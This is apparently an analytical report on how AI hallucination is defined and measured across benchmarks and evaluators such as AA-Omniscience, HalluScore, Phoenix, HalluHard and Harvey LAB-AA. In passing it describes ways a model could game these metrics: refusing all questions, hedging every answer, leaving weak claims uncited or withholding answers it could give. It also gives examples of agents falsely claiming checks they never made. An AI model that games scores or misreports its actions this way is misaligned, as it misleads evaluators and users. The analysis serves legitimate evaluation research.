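The safeguard reduced every model's accuracy, so a developer competing on accuracy would have a reason to leave it out. With a penalty of 1, the safeguard improved every model's score, whether or not the question stated the penalty. Stating the penalty also raised all four models' scores without the safeguard, but they were still overconfident. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores without the safeguard, so they would have scored higher by refusing every question.

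The follow-up also ran GPT-5-mini and o4-mini with and without an instruction to always guess. Without the instruction, o4-mini had the higher accuracy, 20.6% against GPT-5-mini's 16.0%, but with it GPT-5-mini led by 21.8% to 20.2%. The original gap apparently reflected how often each model guessed rather than greater knowledge in o4-mini.

Real users rarely state a threshold, as the follow-up acknowledges, so a model that abstains well in this test may not do so in ordinary use. According to Futurism's *Cure Worse Than the Disease*, the University of Sheffield lecturer Wei Xing argues that users could quickly leave ChatGPT if it admitted ignorance even 30% of the time, and that the changes could greatly increase costs. A company could address the risk of losing users by setting a low threshold for casual questions. The safeguard in the *Nature* experiment supports the concern about cost,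 because it requires generating two answers and comparing them for every question.

### AA-Omniscience's formulas

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes a benchmark that penalises wrong answers. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its original 6,000 questions, which cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models answer from memory, and the prompt tells them that it is better to abstain than to be wrong. A judge then assigns one of four grades. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, in millions of British thermal units per short ton:

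- Correct (c): "24.8"
- Partially correct (p): "25", which is accurate but not precise enough
- Incorrect (i): "28.0"
- Abstained (a): the model says it isn't certain of the value

If each letter stands for the number of responses with that grade, the benchmark's three scores are:

- Accuracy = c ÷ (c + p + i + a)
- Hallucination rate = i ÷ (p + i + a)
- Net score = 100 × (c − i) ÷ (c + p + i + a)

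The net score runs from −100 to 100. Its penalty for a wrong answer is 1, equal to the credit for a correct one, so guessing raises the expected score only when the guess is more than 50% likely to be correct. A model that refused every question would score 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models in the 2025 test. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but note that every model they tested attempted at least 42% of the questions.

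The hallucination rate is the share of a model's responses that are wrong answers, with correct answers excluded from the denominator.

### The same wrong answers, divided three ways

Other evaluators divide wrong answers by all questions, as OpenAI does when it calls o4-mini's 75% error rate its hallucination rate. Dividing wrong answers by attempted questions gives a third rate. The table applies all three methods to the SimpleQA results from Wei and colleagues (2024).

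| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | Wrong ÷ all questions | Wrong ÷ attempted | Wrong ÷ all not correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1% | 19.6% | 75.3% | 19.6% | 79.4% | 20.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 36.1% | 35.0% | 36.1% | 55.5% | 50.8% |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 42.7% | 48.1% | 9.2% | 48.1% | 53.0% | 83.9% |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% | 60.8% | 61.4% | 98.4% |

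Claude 3 Haiku declined three-quarters of the questions and got most of the others wrong. It therefore has the lowest rate of the four when the denominator includes refusals and the highest when it doesn't. Someone deciding whether to believe an answer needs the rate for attempted questions, which is 79.4% for Claude 3 Haiku. Relying on the 20.7% in the last column could lead them to trust a wrong answer.

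*Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) defines a hallucination differently, as any answer to a question that the model should have declined. In one test, the evaluators gave models 100 TruthfulQA questions without supporting evidence and decided that the models should decline them all. Every refusal was therefore scored as correct, and even a true answer from memory counted as a hallucination.

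### How to read the December 2026 figures

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis released a new version of its benchmark without the questions that had become too easy, so earlier scores are not comparable. As of December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranks Claude Fable 5.2, at its Max setting, first for both accuracy (79%) and net score (67). These two figures are enough to estimate its hallucination rate:

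- Wrong answers = 79 − 67 = 12% of all questions
- Questions without a correct answer = 100 − 79 = 21%
- Hallucination rate = 12 ÷ 21 ≈ 57%

The 57% rate is calculated from rounded figures, so the exact rate could be from about 51% to 63%. The model was partially correct or abstained on the remaining 9% of questions. Reading 57% as the share of the model's answers that are false would overestimate that share more than fourfold.

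Gemini 4 Carbon, at its Medium setting, has one of the two lowest hallucination rates, 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a small model from Liquid AI, has a rate of 8%. Neither rate measures how many questions the model answers correctly, as the following hypothetical results for 100 questions illustrate.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: knows half the answers | 50 | 2 | 48 | 4% | 48 |
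| B: knows none of the answers | 0 | 4 | 96 | 4% | −4 |
| C: resembles Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57% | 67 |
| D: C, but declines 40 questions it could answer correctly | 39 | 12 | 49 | 20% | 27 |

Models A and B have the same hallucination rate, even though B never answers correctly. Model D makes as many errors as C and is less useful, but its rate is much lower because withholding correct answers enlarges the denominator.

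Gemini 4 Carbon's accuracy is at most about 66%, because with so few wrong answers, a higher accuracy would give it one of the three best net scores, and Claude Fable 5.2 holds all three at different settings. LFM3-1.7B's accuracy is probably much lower. Artificial Analysis' *Liquid AI* page lists the model with a 6, apparently its score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. Earlier in 2026, Artificial Analysis reported the lowest hallucination rate, 1%, for another very small model, MiniCPM5-1B.

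A low hallucination rate can also raise a model's overall ranking. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on this benchmark makes up 10% of the Intelligence Index, and 1 minus the hallucination rate makes up another 5%. A model that refused every question would get full marks for the second part. If the index is a plain weighted average out of 100, LFM3-1.7B gets 0.92 × 5 = 4.6 points from that part, most of its apparent total of 6.

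### A published definition that cannot fit the figures

*Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, a deeplearning.ai article, defines the hallucination rate as "incorrect answers divided by total answers". It reports 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Both figures can't be right under that definition, because if 54% of the answers were correct, at most 46% could be incorrect.

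The figures fit Artificial Analysis' formula. The model got 54% of questions right and answered 88% of the remaining 46% wrongly, which is about 40.5% of all questions. Subtracting this from 54% gives a net score of about 13.5, close to the 13 in the article. The same calculation for Claude Opus 4.5, with 43% accuracy and a 58% hallucination rate, gives about 10, which matches its reported score.

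Artificial Analysis' own announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), uses "hallucination" in two ways. It defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by the total of wrong answers and abstentions, which leaves out partially correct answers. But its headline finding, that all but three models were "more likely to hallucinate than give a correct answer", compares wrong answers with correct ones. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate, 26%, but an accuracy of only 16%. It therefore answered about 22% of all questions wrongly, which makes it one of the models "more likely to hallucinate" than to answer correctly.

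### Whether every wrong answer is a hallucination

OpenAI says a model hallucinates when it "confidently generates an answer that isn't true", but its SimpleQA error rate also includes tentative wrong answers. *HalluScore*, the benchmark of 827 Arabic questions, counts these separately. Its annotators label a wrong answer a hallucination if the model presents it as fact, but only an error if the model expresses doubt.

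One of its questions asks when the schistosomiasis worm was discovered. Theodor Bilharz discovered it in 1851. The table shows how three benchmarks' rules apply to possible replies.

| Reply | SimpleQA | AA-Omniscience | HalluScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1861" | Incorrect | Incorrect, so a hallucination | Hallucination |
| "I'm not sure, but perhaps 1861" | Incorrect | Incorrect, so a hallucination | Error only |
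| "I don't know" | Not attempted | Abstained | Error only |
| "1851, by Louis Pasteur" | Correct | Correct | Not a hallucination, but partly hallucinated |

HalluScore's rule reflects the fact that a user who reads "I'm not sure" has a reason to check the date. But a model could lower its hallucination rate by adding a phrase of doubt to every answer, without getting more of them right. SimpleQA's rule prevents this, but it treats a wrong answer given with honest doubt as harshly as one stated confidently. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that dividing responses into correct, incorrect and "I don't know" ignores degrees of uncertainty and the severity of errors.

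HalluScore's annotators still count a reply as a hallucination if it hedges only with a phrase such as "many people believe", which attributes the claim to others without indicating that the model is unsure.

Of the 17 models HalluScore tested, GPT-5 had the lowest rate of factual hallucination, 25.15%, while OpenAI's o3 reached 80.05%. The main results do not report other errors separately, so they do not show how much distinguishing them from hallucinations changed the scores. The effect may have been small, because the prompt told models to answer briefly and without additional details, which discourages expressions of doubt. The rates are also higher than they would be on ordinary questions, because HalluScore selected for difficulty. It kept only 327 of 1,153 candidate questions, dropping those on which two or fewer models hallucinated, and then added 500 new questions of the kinds that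 had proved difficult.

A correct answer can also contain a hallucination, as the reply about Pasteur does. HalluScore reports such cases separately, and its results table gives values from 0.00 to 0.04 under a percentage heading. These are probably proportions, since 0.01% of 827 answers would be less than one answer. If so, up to about 4% of a model's answers were right about the main point but included an invented or inaccurate detail, and the main hallucination rate excludes them.

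## 2026: hallucination measured against an agent's whole conversation

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a search engine, a company database or a payment system. It can hallucinate about its own actions as well as about facts. For example, it may describe a file it never opened, or tell a customer that it has issued a refund when it hasn't. To catch these errors, an evaluator needs a record of what the agent read and did.

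### Three versions of one Phoenix evaluator

Arize originally built Phoenix's hallucination evaluator for answers based on retrieved documents. The judge received a question, a reference text and an answer, and had to reply "factual" or "hallucinated". Arize's instructions defined a hallucination as an answer that "is not based on the reference text" or assumes information missing from it. Despite the label "factual", the evaluator tested faithfulness, so a wrong answer copied from an outdated policy would pass.

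Arize warned that the evaluator was not useful for public facts such as Michael Jordan's birthday. In Arize's early tests, GPT-4 as the judge had a precision of 0.93 and a recall of 0.72, while Google's PaLM 2 had a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.44. If "hallucinated" was the label to detect, as is usual, PaLM 2 raised no false alarms but missed more than half of the hallucinated answers.

On January 21, 2026, Arize deprecated its hallucination evaluator and added a Faithfulness evaluator to replace it. NewReleases' *arize-phoenix-v12.31.0* (2026) reproduces the release notes. The new evaluator does much the same job under a more accurate name.

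In August, "Hallucination" returned as the name of an evaluator, with a different meaning. The evaluator, described in Arize's *Chat Completions Proxy, AI Query, and Annotation Charts* (2026), compares a response with the preceding conversation, including the agent's tool calls and their results.

| Phoenix evaluator | What the judge compares the response with | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination, deprecated in January 2026 | A reference text | Factual or hallucinated |
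| Faithfulness, added in January 2026 | One block of context | Faithful (1) or unfaithful (0) |
| Hallucination, announced in August 2026 | The whole conversation | Grounded (0) or hallucinated (1) |

### What counts as evidence in a conversation

The judge in the August version receives a transcript and the response to be graded. According to Arize, user messages, tool results and retrieved documents count as ground truth, but the assistant's own earlier statements do not. Without this rule, an agent could invent a deadline in one message and cite that message as support in the next. Arize tells developers to label every turn with its speaker, because otherwise the judge cannot tell a tool result from an unverified claim.

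Every claim in a grounded response must restate something in the record or follow necessarily from it. General knowledge is exempt unless it contradicts the record. A specific claim about the customer's situation counts as hallucinated if the record doesn't contain it, even if nothing contradicts it. DeepEval's faithfulness metric would pass such a claim by default.

In Arize's example, a user asks about the refund window. The agent looks up the policy, which gives 30 days from delivery, and reports this correctly. The user then asks about electronics, and the agent answers 90 days without looking anything up. The evaluator labels this answer "hallucinated". The table applies the same rules to three other possible answers.

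| Answer about electronics | Likely label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "You have 90 days" | Hallucinated | Neither the user nor a tool supplied this figure |
| "The policy gives 30 days and doesn't mention electronics" | Grounded | It accurately describes the tool result |
| "I've checked the electronics policy, and it's also 30 days" | Hallucinated | The agent made no second check |
| "You have 30 days" | Uncertain | The general rule may cover electronics, but the tool result doesn't settle it |

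The first answer would count as hallucinated even if the shop did allow 90 days for electronics.

Treating user messages as ground truth makes sense for things the user knows, such as which laptop they bought, but works less well for the shop's rules. If a customer mistakenly wrote that electronics have a 90-day limit and the agent agreed, a judge that followed the evidence rule literally could label the reply grounded, because the customer's message counts as evidence.

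The exemption for general knowledge also leaves the judge to decide what counts as general knowledge. A wrong birthday for Michael Jordan might pass if the judge accepted it as correct. Phoenix has a separate Correctness evaluator for public facts of this kind.

When developers run the August evaluator inside Phoenix, the judge also receives any tool calls in the response. If an agent made up an order number in a refund request, the judge could flag the number even if the agent's message to the customer never mentioned it.

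### Why the old and new scores are not comparable

Arize warns users not to compare results from the August evaluator directly with stored results from its predecessor, and says that dashboards, thresholds and filters may need changing. For example, a dashboard's count of answers labelled "factual" would fall to zero after the switch, because the new evaluator never returns that label.

Renaming the labels in the old data would not solve the problem, because the evidence given to the judge has changed too. Suppose a chatbot tells a customer, "Your laptop arrived on March 3, so you can return it until March 17." It found the 14-day limit in a policy document and the delivery date in the order database. If the old judge received only the policy, it should have labeled the answer hallucinated, since the policy doesn't contain the delivery date. The new judge also receives the database result,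 so it should label the answer grounded.

The new judge can also flag answers that the old one would have passed. If a developer had given the old judge the shop's full handbook, it would have counted a lucky guess that matched the handbook as factual. The new judge should flag the same guess if the agent never opened the handbook. A team's hallucination rate could therefore rise or fall after the switch even if its agent's behavior didn't change.

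Phoenix's two current evaluators also score in opposite directions. A well-supported response gets 1 for faithfulness and 0 for hallucination, and an invented one gets the reverse, so averaging the two scores would give 0.5 in both cases.

### The same evidence with a more lenient pass mark

The Strands Agents faithfulness evaluator also judges a response against the conversation, including tool activity, but its pass mark is 0.5, so some responses with unsupported claims pass. In an example from Strands Agents, a user asks what search results said about Python. The agent correctly reports that they describe it as a programming language, then adds that it is the fastest one. The results don't support that claim, and Python is known for being slow, but the response scores 0.5 and passes. Phoenix's rule should fail it, because that rule requires support for every claim.

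In another example, the agent replies that Guido van Rossum created Python in 1991 and that it is the most popular language. The reply scores 0.25 because the search results contain neither claim. A Phoenix judge might accept the date and the creator's name as general knowledge, although the user asked only about the search results.

Strands Agents lists all earlier messages as evidence, without excluding the agent's own. A judge could therefore accept an invented deadline because the agent had already stated it. Arize's rule prevents this if the judge follows it.

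Both evaluators need a complete record. If the logging software failed to save a tool result, a response that reported it accurately would look invented, and the developer might try to fix an agent that was working properly.

### HalluHard: checking the sources that a model cites

If the user supplies no documents, the conversation may contain no evidence for the answer. In *HALLUHARD*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) define a hallucination as output that neither the model's learned knowledge nor the supplied documents support. Because they cannot look up what a model has learned, they tell the model to cite a source for each factual claim, and they then check the source themselves.

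The benchmark has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Half of the research questions come from papers with more than 1,000 citations and half from papers with 5 to 30. Another LLM plays the user and asks a follow-up question after each of the model's first two replies, so each conversation contains three replies.

For the three subjects other than programming, the checking works as follows:

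1. An LLM extracts claims that come with a citation, and the researchers sample five from each reply.
2. The judging system searches the web for evidence, up to five times per claim. It can read whole web pages and PDFs, whereas SAFE sees only the snippets in search results.
3. The judge decides whether the cited source exists and whether it supports the claim. If the answer to either question is no, the claim counts as hallucinated.

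One claim in the paper is that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge", with a citation to the SimpleQA paper. The claim passes the source check because the cited paper exists, but it fails the content check because SimpleQA requires questions whose answers don't change over time.

Programming answers rarely cite sources, so the judge checks for invented software packages, functions and installation commands instead. For example, a reply might call `read_jsonl` from the Python package pandas, which has no such function. A reply with even one such error counts as hallucinated.

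The table gives hallucination rates for some of the 17 model configurations in the original study. The programming percentages are shares of replies, while the others are shares of checked claims. The average combines the two.

| Model | Legal | Research | Medical | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with web search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
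| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0% | 84.1% | 85.9% | 31.7% | 61.9% |
| GPT-5 nano | 77.3% | 96.9% | 95.3% | 71.0% | 85.1% |

Developers have since released newer models. A true claim with the wrong citation counts as a hallucination, so a rate of 84% in the table does not mean that 84% of the claims were false. A model without web search has to cite sources from memory. A model could also lower its rate by leaving its weakest claims uncited, because the judge checks only cited claims.

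Web search greatly reduced hallucination rates on research and medical questions, but it slightly raised GPT-5.2 Thinking's rate on legal questions and Claude Opus 4.5's rate on programming questions.

| Model, research questions | Failed the source check | Failed the support check | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with web search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 52.6% |
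| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 29.6% |

With web search, both models rarely failed the check for whether a cited source exists, but they still often attributed claims to sources that did not support them. Fan and colleagues suggest that this happened partly because the models could not open PDFs from their search results, and many research papers are available mainly as PDFs. Nearly every hallucinated claim failed the support check, so an evaluator that checked only whether citations exist would have missed most of the hallucinations. For Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, it would have found a hallucination rate of 7.0% instead of 29.6%.

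Outside programming, models tended to hallucinate more in later replies. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first reply reappeared later in the conversation. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models building on their own earlier mistakes, which supports Arize's decision not to count an assistant's earlier statements as evidence. Programming errors became less common as conversations went on, probably because the follow-up questions were narrower.

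To test the judge, two postgraduate students labelled just over 120 claims from ten replies to research questions. The judge matched their agreed labels 97.0% of the time on whether the source was right and 87.9% on whether it supported the claim. The students agreed on 92.5% of the support decisions. The judge is reasonably good at checking support, which is the harder task, but the sample is small and includes no legal or medical claims. Gaps of a few points between models may not reflect real differences.

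### Harvey LAB-AA: one hallucination cancels a correct answer

Evaluators of legal work have reason to test correctness and hallucination separately, because a memo can cover every required point and still contain an invented contract term. Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers, publishes the Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB). In each task, an agent receives a closed set of documents and must produce work that a lawyer could review. Harvey grades the work with a rubric, a list of criteria experts wrote for that task.

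LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026) describes a task about the fictional purchase of a software company for $458 million. The agent has to read eight important contracts and other documents, find the clauses that apply when the company changes owner, assess the risks, and draft a memo. To pass, it must meet all 57 criteria in the rubric, with no partial credit.

Artificial Analysis runs its own version on 120 private tasks from 24 areas of law. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* adds a hallucination check, because Harvey's studies found that hallucinations strongly affected which work lawyers preferred. The score for each task combines two tests:

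- **Correctness:** Three LLM judges grade the work against the rubric. The task's initial score is the share of judges who find that it meets every criterion.
- **Hallucination:** The evaluators compare the work with the source documents. If it contains a material hallucination, one that would mislead a reader on a substantive point, the task's score becomes 0.

If two of the three judges passed every criterion, the task would score 67%. A single material hallucination would reduce that to 0, while a minor one would leave it unchanged. The final score is the average over all tasks.

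The table gives results for five models as of December 2026. The criterion pass rate measures how well the work met the rubrics before the hallucination check.

| Model and setting | Final score | Criterion pass rate | Material hallucinations per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 (Max) | 20.8% | 94.4% | 0.03 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (Max) | 15.0% | 93.8% | 0.06 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Max) | 8.9% | 96.0% | 1.68 |
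| GPT-6.2 Astra (Medium) | 8.1% | 90.5% | 0.03 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 7.2% | 91.0% | 0.75 |

The hallucination check is only one reason for the low final scores. If a model had an independent 96% chance of meeting each of 57 criteria, it would meet all of them only about 10% of the time. The leaderboard doesn't give the score before the hallucination check, so readers can't tell how many otherwise perfect memos lost credit because of it. They can't work this out from the average number of hallucinations either, because one memo can contain several.

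Muse Spark 1.3, from Meta, has the highest criterion pass rate among the 15 leading entries but ranks tenth by final score. Its work contains about 56 times as many material hallucinations per task as GPT-6.2 Astra's at the Medium setting, yet their final scores are less than one percentage point apart. GPT-6.2 Astra rarely invents anything material but misses more criteria. A lawyer should therefore concentrate on checking the statements in Muse Spark's memo against the contracts, but look harder for omissions in GPT-6.2 Astra's.

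## 2024 to 2026: attempts at one definition

By 2026, "hallucination" could refer to a year that a news article never mentions, a wrong birthday, a citation to the wrong paper, or a refund deadline that an agent never looked up. Several groups of researchers have tried to replace these meanings with one definition.

A 2024 literature audit by Venkit and colleagues found that fewer papers define "hallucination". Researchers also disagreed on the word itself, and about 40% preferred "fabrication", according to Kim and colleagues.

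Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title, published at five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35% defined a hallucination as a confident or plausible error, and 23% treated detecting hallucinations as a different task from estimating a model's uncertainty. They also surveyed 24 of the papers' first authors, and 23 said researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so. The survey is small, but it suggests that many researchers use looser definitions than the ones they endorse.

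### Definitions based on training data

*HalluLens* proposes identifying hallucinations by comparing a model's output only with what the model had access to. An intrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the input, and an extrinsic one is inconsistent with the training data. Summarisation researchers had defined both terms relative to the source document. *HalluLens* uses "factuality" for whether the output is true, and treats it as a separate question.

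Suppose a user asks a model whose training data ends in September 2023 about the latest Summer Olympics, and it answers that they took place in Tokyo in 2021. This answer is wrong after the 2024 Games in Paris, but it is not a hallucination because it matches the training data. In another example, a user supplies a document that says the 2024 Olympics took place on Mars and asks where they took place according to the document. The answer "Paris" is true, but it is a hallucination because it contradicts the input.

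One argument for this separation is that the two problems need different remedies. A model that declines to answer when its confidence is low will hallucinate less, but it will still lack the same facts. Retrieving documents can supply them.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Loki's Dance of Illusions*, a survey of hallucination research, give formulas that use both truth and training data. Let D be the set of all true factual statements and X the facts in the training data. Then:

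- Factual hallucination = at least one statement in the response is not in D
- Procedural hallucination = every statement in the response is in D, but no item in X supports any of them

The second formula counts lucky guesses as hallucinations, such as when a model guesses a stranger's birthday and happens to be right. Li and colleagues include these cases because a model that is right by accident is unreliable.

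The table applies both definitions to two statements, one true and one false, that a model makes without a supplied document. For the false statement, we assume that some web pages in the training data say Joe Biden became president in 2020, although he was inaugurated in January 2021.

| Statement | *HalluLens* | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A correct birthday that appears nowhere in the training data | Extrinsic hallucination | Procedural hallucination |
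| "Biden became president in 2020", copied from the training data | Not a hallucination | Factual hallucination |

The definitions differ on whether a false statement is a hallucination when some of the training data supports it. *HalluLens* does not count it as one, so the superstitions that models repeat in TruthfulQA would not be hallucinations. Li and colleagues assume in their formulas that everything in X is true, which rules out the case in the second row, but later in the survey they divide the training data into correct and incorrect parts.

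The procedural formula also has gaps. It counts a response as a hallucination only if every statement in it lacks support, so a lucky guess would not count if the model added one well-known fact to it. And it checks training items one at a time, so it would count a sound inference as a hallucination if the model had to combine two items to reach it.

In practice, outside evaluators usually cannot search a model's training data. *HalluLens* therefore uses Wikipedia as a stand-in, on the assumption that most advanced models have trained on it. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) calls this "a documented approximation", which other benchmarks make without saying so.

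Because of this approximation, the short-question part of *HalluLens* in practice measures correctness against Wikipedia, much as a factuality test would. It takes each reference answer from a Wikipedia page, and its hallucination rate is the share of attempted answers that a judge finds incorrect or unverifiable. If a model repeated an error from another website in its training data, the answer would be consistent with that data but would still count as a hallucination.

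Another part of the benchmark fits the definition better. It uses questions about things that do not exist, such as a Hong Kong bookstore called Storyhouse, and counts any details the model supplies as hallucinated. No training data could support those details unless a real thing shares the name.

### A reference world and a rule for conflicts

In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, first released in December 2025 and revised in June 2026, Liu and colleagues do not choose one comparison text for every task. They argue that each existing definition already assumes an answer to the same few questions, and that evaluators should state those answers:

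- **Reference world (W):** What counts as true for this task? It could be an article, a database or the current state of a web page.
- **View (V):** Which part of the reference world can the model see?
- **Conflict policy (P):** Which source prevails if two disagree?
- **Truth function (T):** Given W and P, is each claim true, false or unknown?

If x is the input and c is a claim in the output, the definition is:

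- The output hallucinates if and only if T(x, c) = false for at least one claim c

Liu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a passage that says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London. A model replies, when asked where Holmes lives, that he is a fictional character with no real address. Whether this reply counts as a hallucination depends on the conflict policy, as it does for the more obvious reply in the second row.

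| Reply | The passage overrides outside knowledge | Real-world facts override the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Holmes is fictional and has no real address | Hallucination | Not a hallucination |
| Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street | Not a hallucination | Hallucination |

The first reply contains two claims. Under the first policy, the claim that Holmes is fictional is unknown, because the passage doesn't mention it. The claim that Holmes has no address is false, which is enough to determine the reply's label. The label in the last cell depends on reading the reply as a statement about the real world. A reader who took it as a statement about the stories would call it true, so the evaluator also has to decide which of the two the reply is about.

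### Three toolkit metrics in the same terms

The same components describe the toolkit metrics. The last column shows how each metric treats a claim that its reference world neither supports nor contradicts.

| Metric | Reference world | What the model sees | What prevails | Claim left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference-based correctness (Ragas factual correctness) | The reference answer | The question and any retrieved text | The reference answer | Lowers precision |
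| Support-based faithfulness (Ragas) | The retrieved context | The question and the context | The context, over the model's memory | Lowers the score |
| Conversation-based hallucination (Phoenix, August 2026) | User messages, tool results and documents | The whole conversation | That record, over the agent's own earlier statements | Hallucinated, unless it is general knowledge |

The model usually cannot see the reference answer that a correctness metric treats as the truth.

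Under Liu and colleagues' definition, every claim in the last column would be "unknown" and none would count as a hallucination. DeepEval's faithfulness metric is closer to this rule because by default it penalises only contradicted claims. But it reports a share of claims, while Liu and colleagues' definition gives one verdict on the whole output.

The definition covers only the claims that an output makes, so it has no equivalent of correctness recall. If a summary left out the most important event in an article, the omission would not count as a hallucination.

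### Whether the definition covers the earlier ones

Liu and colleagues write that their definition subsumes the earlier ones, but the 2020 research on news summaries is a difficult case for that claim. Maynez and colleagues counted the unsupported "2016" in the Goldsmith summary as a hallucination. If the article is the reference world, the year is unknown, so under the new definition it is not a hallucination.

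Extrinsic hallucinations were far more common than intrinsic ones in those summaries, so this is not a rare exception. Some extrinsic hallucinations, such as the wrong surname "Goldwin", contradict the article and would still count, but many would not.

Liu and colleagues' examples differ on whether an invented detail is unknown or false. In one, a model answers a question about Freedonia, a fictional country in a Marx Brothers film, and adds that the country has two million people. They mark the population "unknown". In another, about a summary of a company's earnings, they stipulate that the source article is a "complete and authoritative description of the events". If the article is complete, anything it omits did not happen, so an invented detail is false.

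They could therefore reply that the 2020 definition is a special case in which the evaluator declares the source complete. This would make "2016" a hallucination. But the earnings article doesn't mention a dividend, so if it is complete, "TechCorp paid a dividend" is false and "TechCorp paid no dividend" is true. Maynez and colleagues' annotators would have marked both statements as hallucinations, because the article supports neither.

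An evaluator could avoid this by making the truth function return "false" for every unsupported claim. That reproduces the 2020 definition exactly within the framework, but "false" would then only mean "unsupported". A statement and its denial could both be "false", and a hallucination would no longer have to conflict with the reference world.

Other definitions also conflict with the one Liu and colleagues propose. If the training data is the reference world, a correct birthday that appears nowhere in it counts as unknown, yet *HalluLens* counts it as a hallucination. Huang and colleagues count the reply "Paris" to a translation request as a hallucination, but Liu and colleagues class ignored instructions as a separate kind of error. Their narrower definition may be sensible, but it excludes some errors that earlier work called hallucinations.

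Researchers still disagree about how to classify unsupported claims. *Halluverse-M^3* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, defines a hallucination as content that the reference does not support. Valjakka and colleagues rejected this rule when they labelled answers for factual correctness.

### Whether hallucination is a problem of confidence

Some researchers regard hallucination mainly as a failure of calibration, meaning that a model's confidence does not match how often it is right. On this view, a model would largely stop hallucinating if it abstained whenever it was unsure. Liu and colleagues associate this view with Kalai and colleagues' work on the incentive to guess.

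Liu and colleagues answer with the example of an agent that must submit a form but whose internal picture of the web page lacks the "Submit" button. A well-calibrated agent would say it is unsure how to continue. It would not hallucinate, but the task would still fail, so better calibration cannot replace an accurate picture of the page.

That is a good argument against relying on abstention alone. It is a weaker argument against the calibration view, because the unsure agent has not hallucinated by Liu and colleagues' own definition, so calibration solved that problem even though a different one remains.

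Their account of guessing is also inconsistent. They say the definition targets only errors in a model's picture of the world, and they list separately the case in which a model represents its uncertainty internally but has learned to sound confident. But the formula checks only the claims in the output, so a false birthday meets the definition in either case.

Kim and colleagues make confidence part of the definition, as *HalluScore* does. For them, a hallucination is an incorrect answer given without any expression of doubt. They then test whether rewording the question, changing the instructions or changing how the model selects its words produces the right answer:

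- If at least one variation does, the error is a **semantic illusion**. The model has the knowledge but applies it inconsistently, like people who answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know that the ark was Noah's.
- If none does, and the model never expresses doubt, the error is a **confabulation**. The model probably lacks the knowledge or cannot reach it.

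The distinction has practical value. When Kim and colleagues re-evaluated 14 published methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations, the methods for reducing them worked far better on semantic illusions than on confabulations. The detection methods flagged expressions of uncertainty more often than confident errors. About ten rewordings of a question were enough to produce fairly stable labels.

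But the formal labels do not always match the definition, because they apply to a question and all its variations together. Suppose a model answers "I don't know" when asked who invented the telephone, then answers correctly when the question is reworded. This counts as a semantic illusion, and therefore a hallucination, although the model never said anything false. If the model instead confidently answers "Thomas Edison" to the original question, never gets the answer right, and says "I don't know" to just one variation, this counts as uncertainty, although its original answer was a confident error.

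### Whether different tasks need different definitions

Another objection is that a summariser, a question-answering system and a web agent fail in different ways and need different fixes, so a shared definition has little practical use. Liu and colleagues reply that a shared definition helps predict which fixes will transfer. Retrieval, for example, gives a model a better view of the reference world, which helps greatly when that world consists of facts in documents but much less when it is the state of a running program. They also say the definition explains how a model can become more faithful in summaries while becoming less accurate about facts.

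These explanations are plausible, but they depend mainly on stating what an evaluator compares an output with. Two teams could both state this and still define hallucination differently, so the case for making the assumptions explicit is stronger than the case for one definition.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that making them explicit doesn't remove the hard choices. No complete reference world exists for open-ended questions, so evaluators have to use a limited source, such as a dated copy of Wikipedia. Trustworthy sources may disagree, and the rule for choosing between them can be subjective. Evaluators also need a way to handle hedged claims. They could check "X is 70% likely", but Liu and colleagues leave the vaguer "X is likely" outside the definition.

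A single yes-or-no definition also ignores how much harm an error does. Reiter (2025), in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, gives the example of a system that summarises a doctor's conversation with a patient. Wrongly recording that the patient was vomiting could lead to inappropriate treatment, but wrongly recording that the patient's wife was vomiting probably would not. Liu and colleagues' definition treats the two summaries alike because each contains one false claim.

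### HalluWorld: tests in which a program knows the truth

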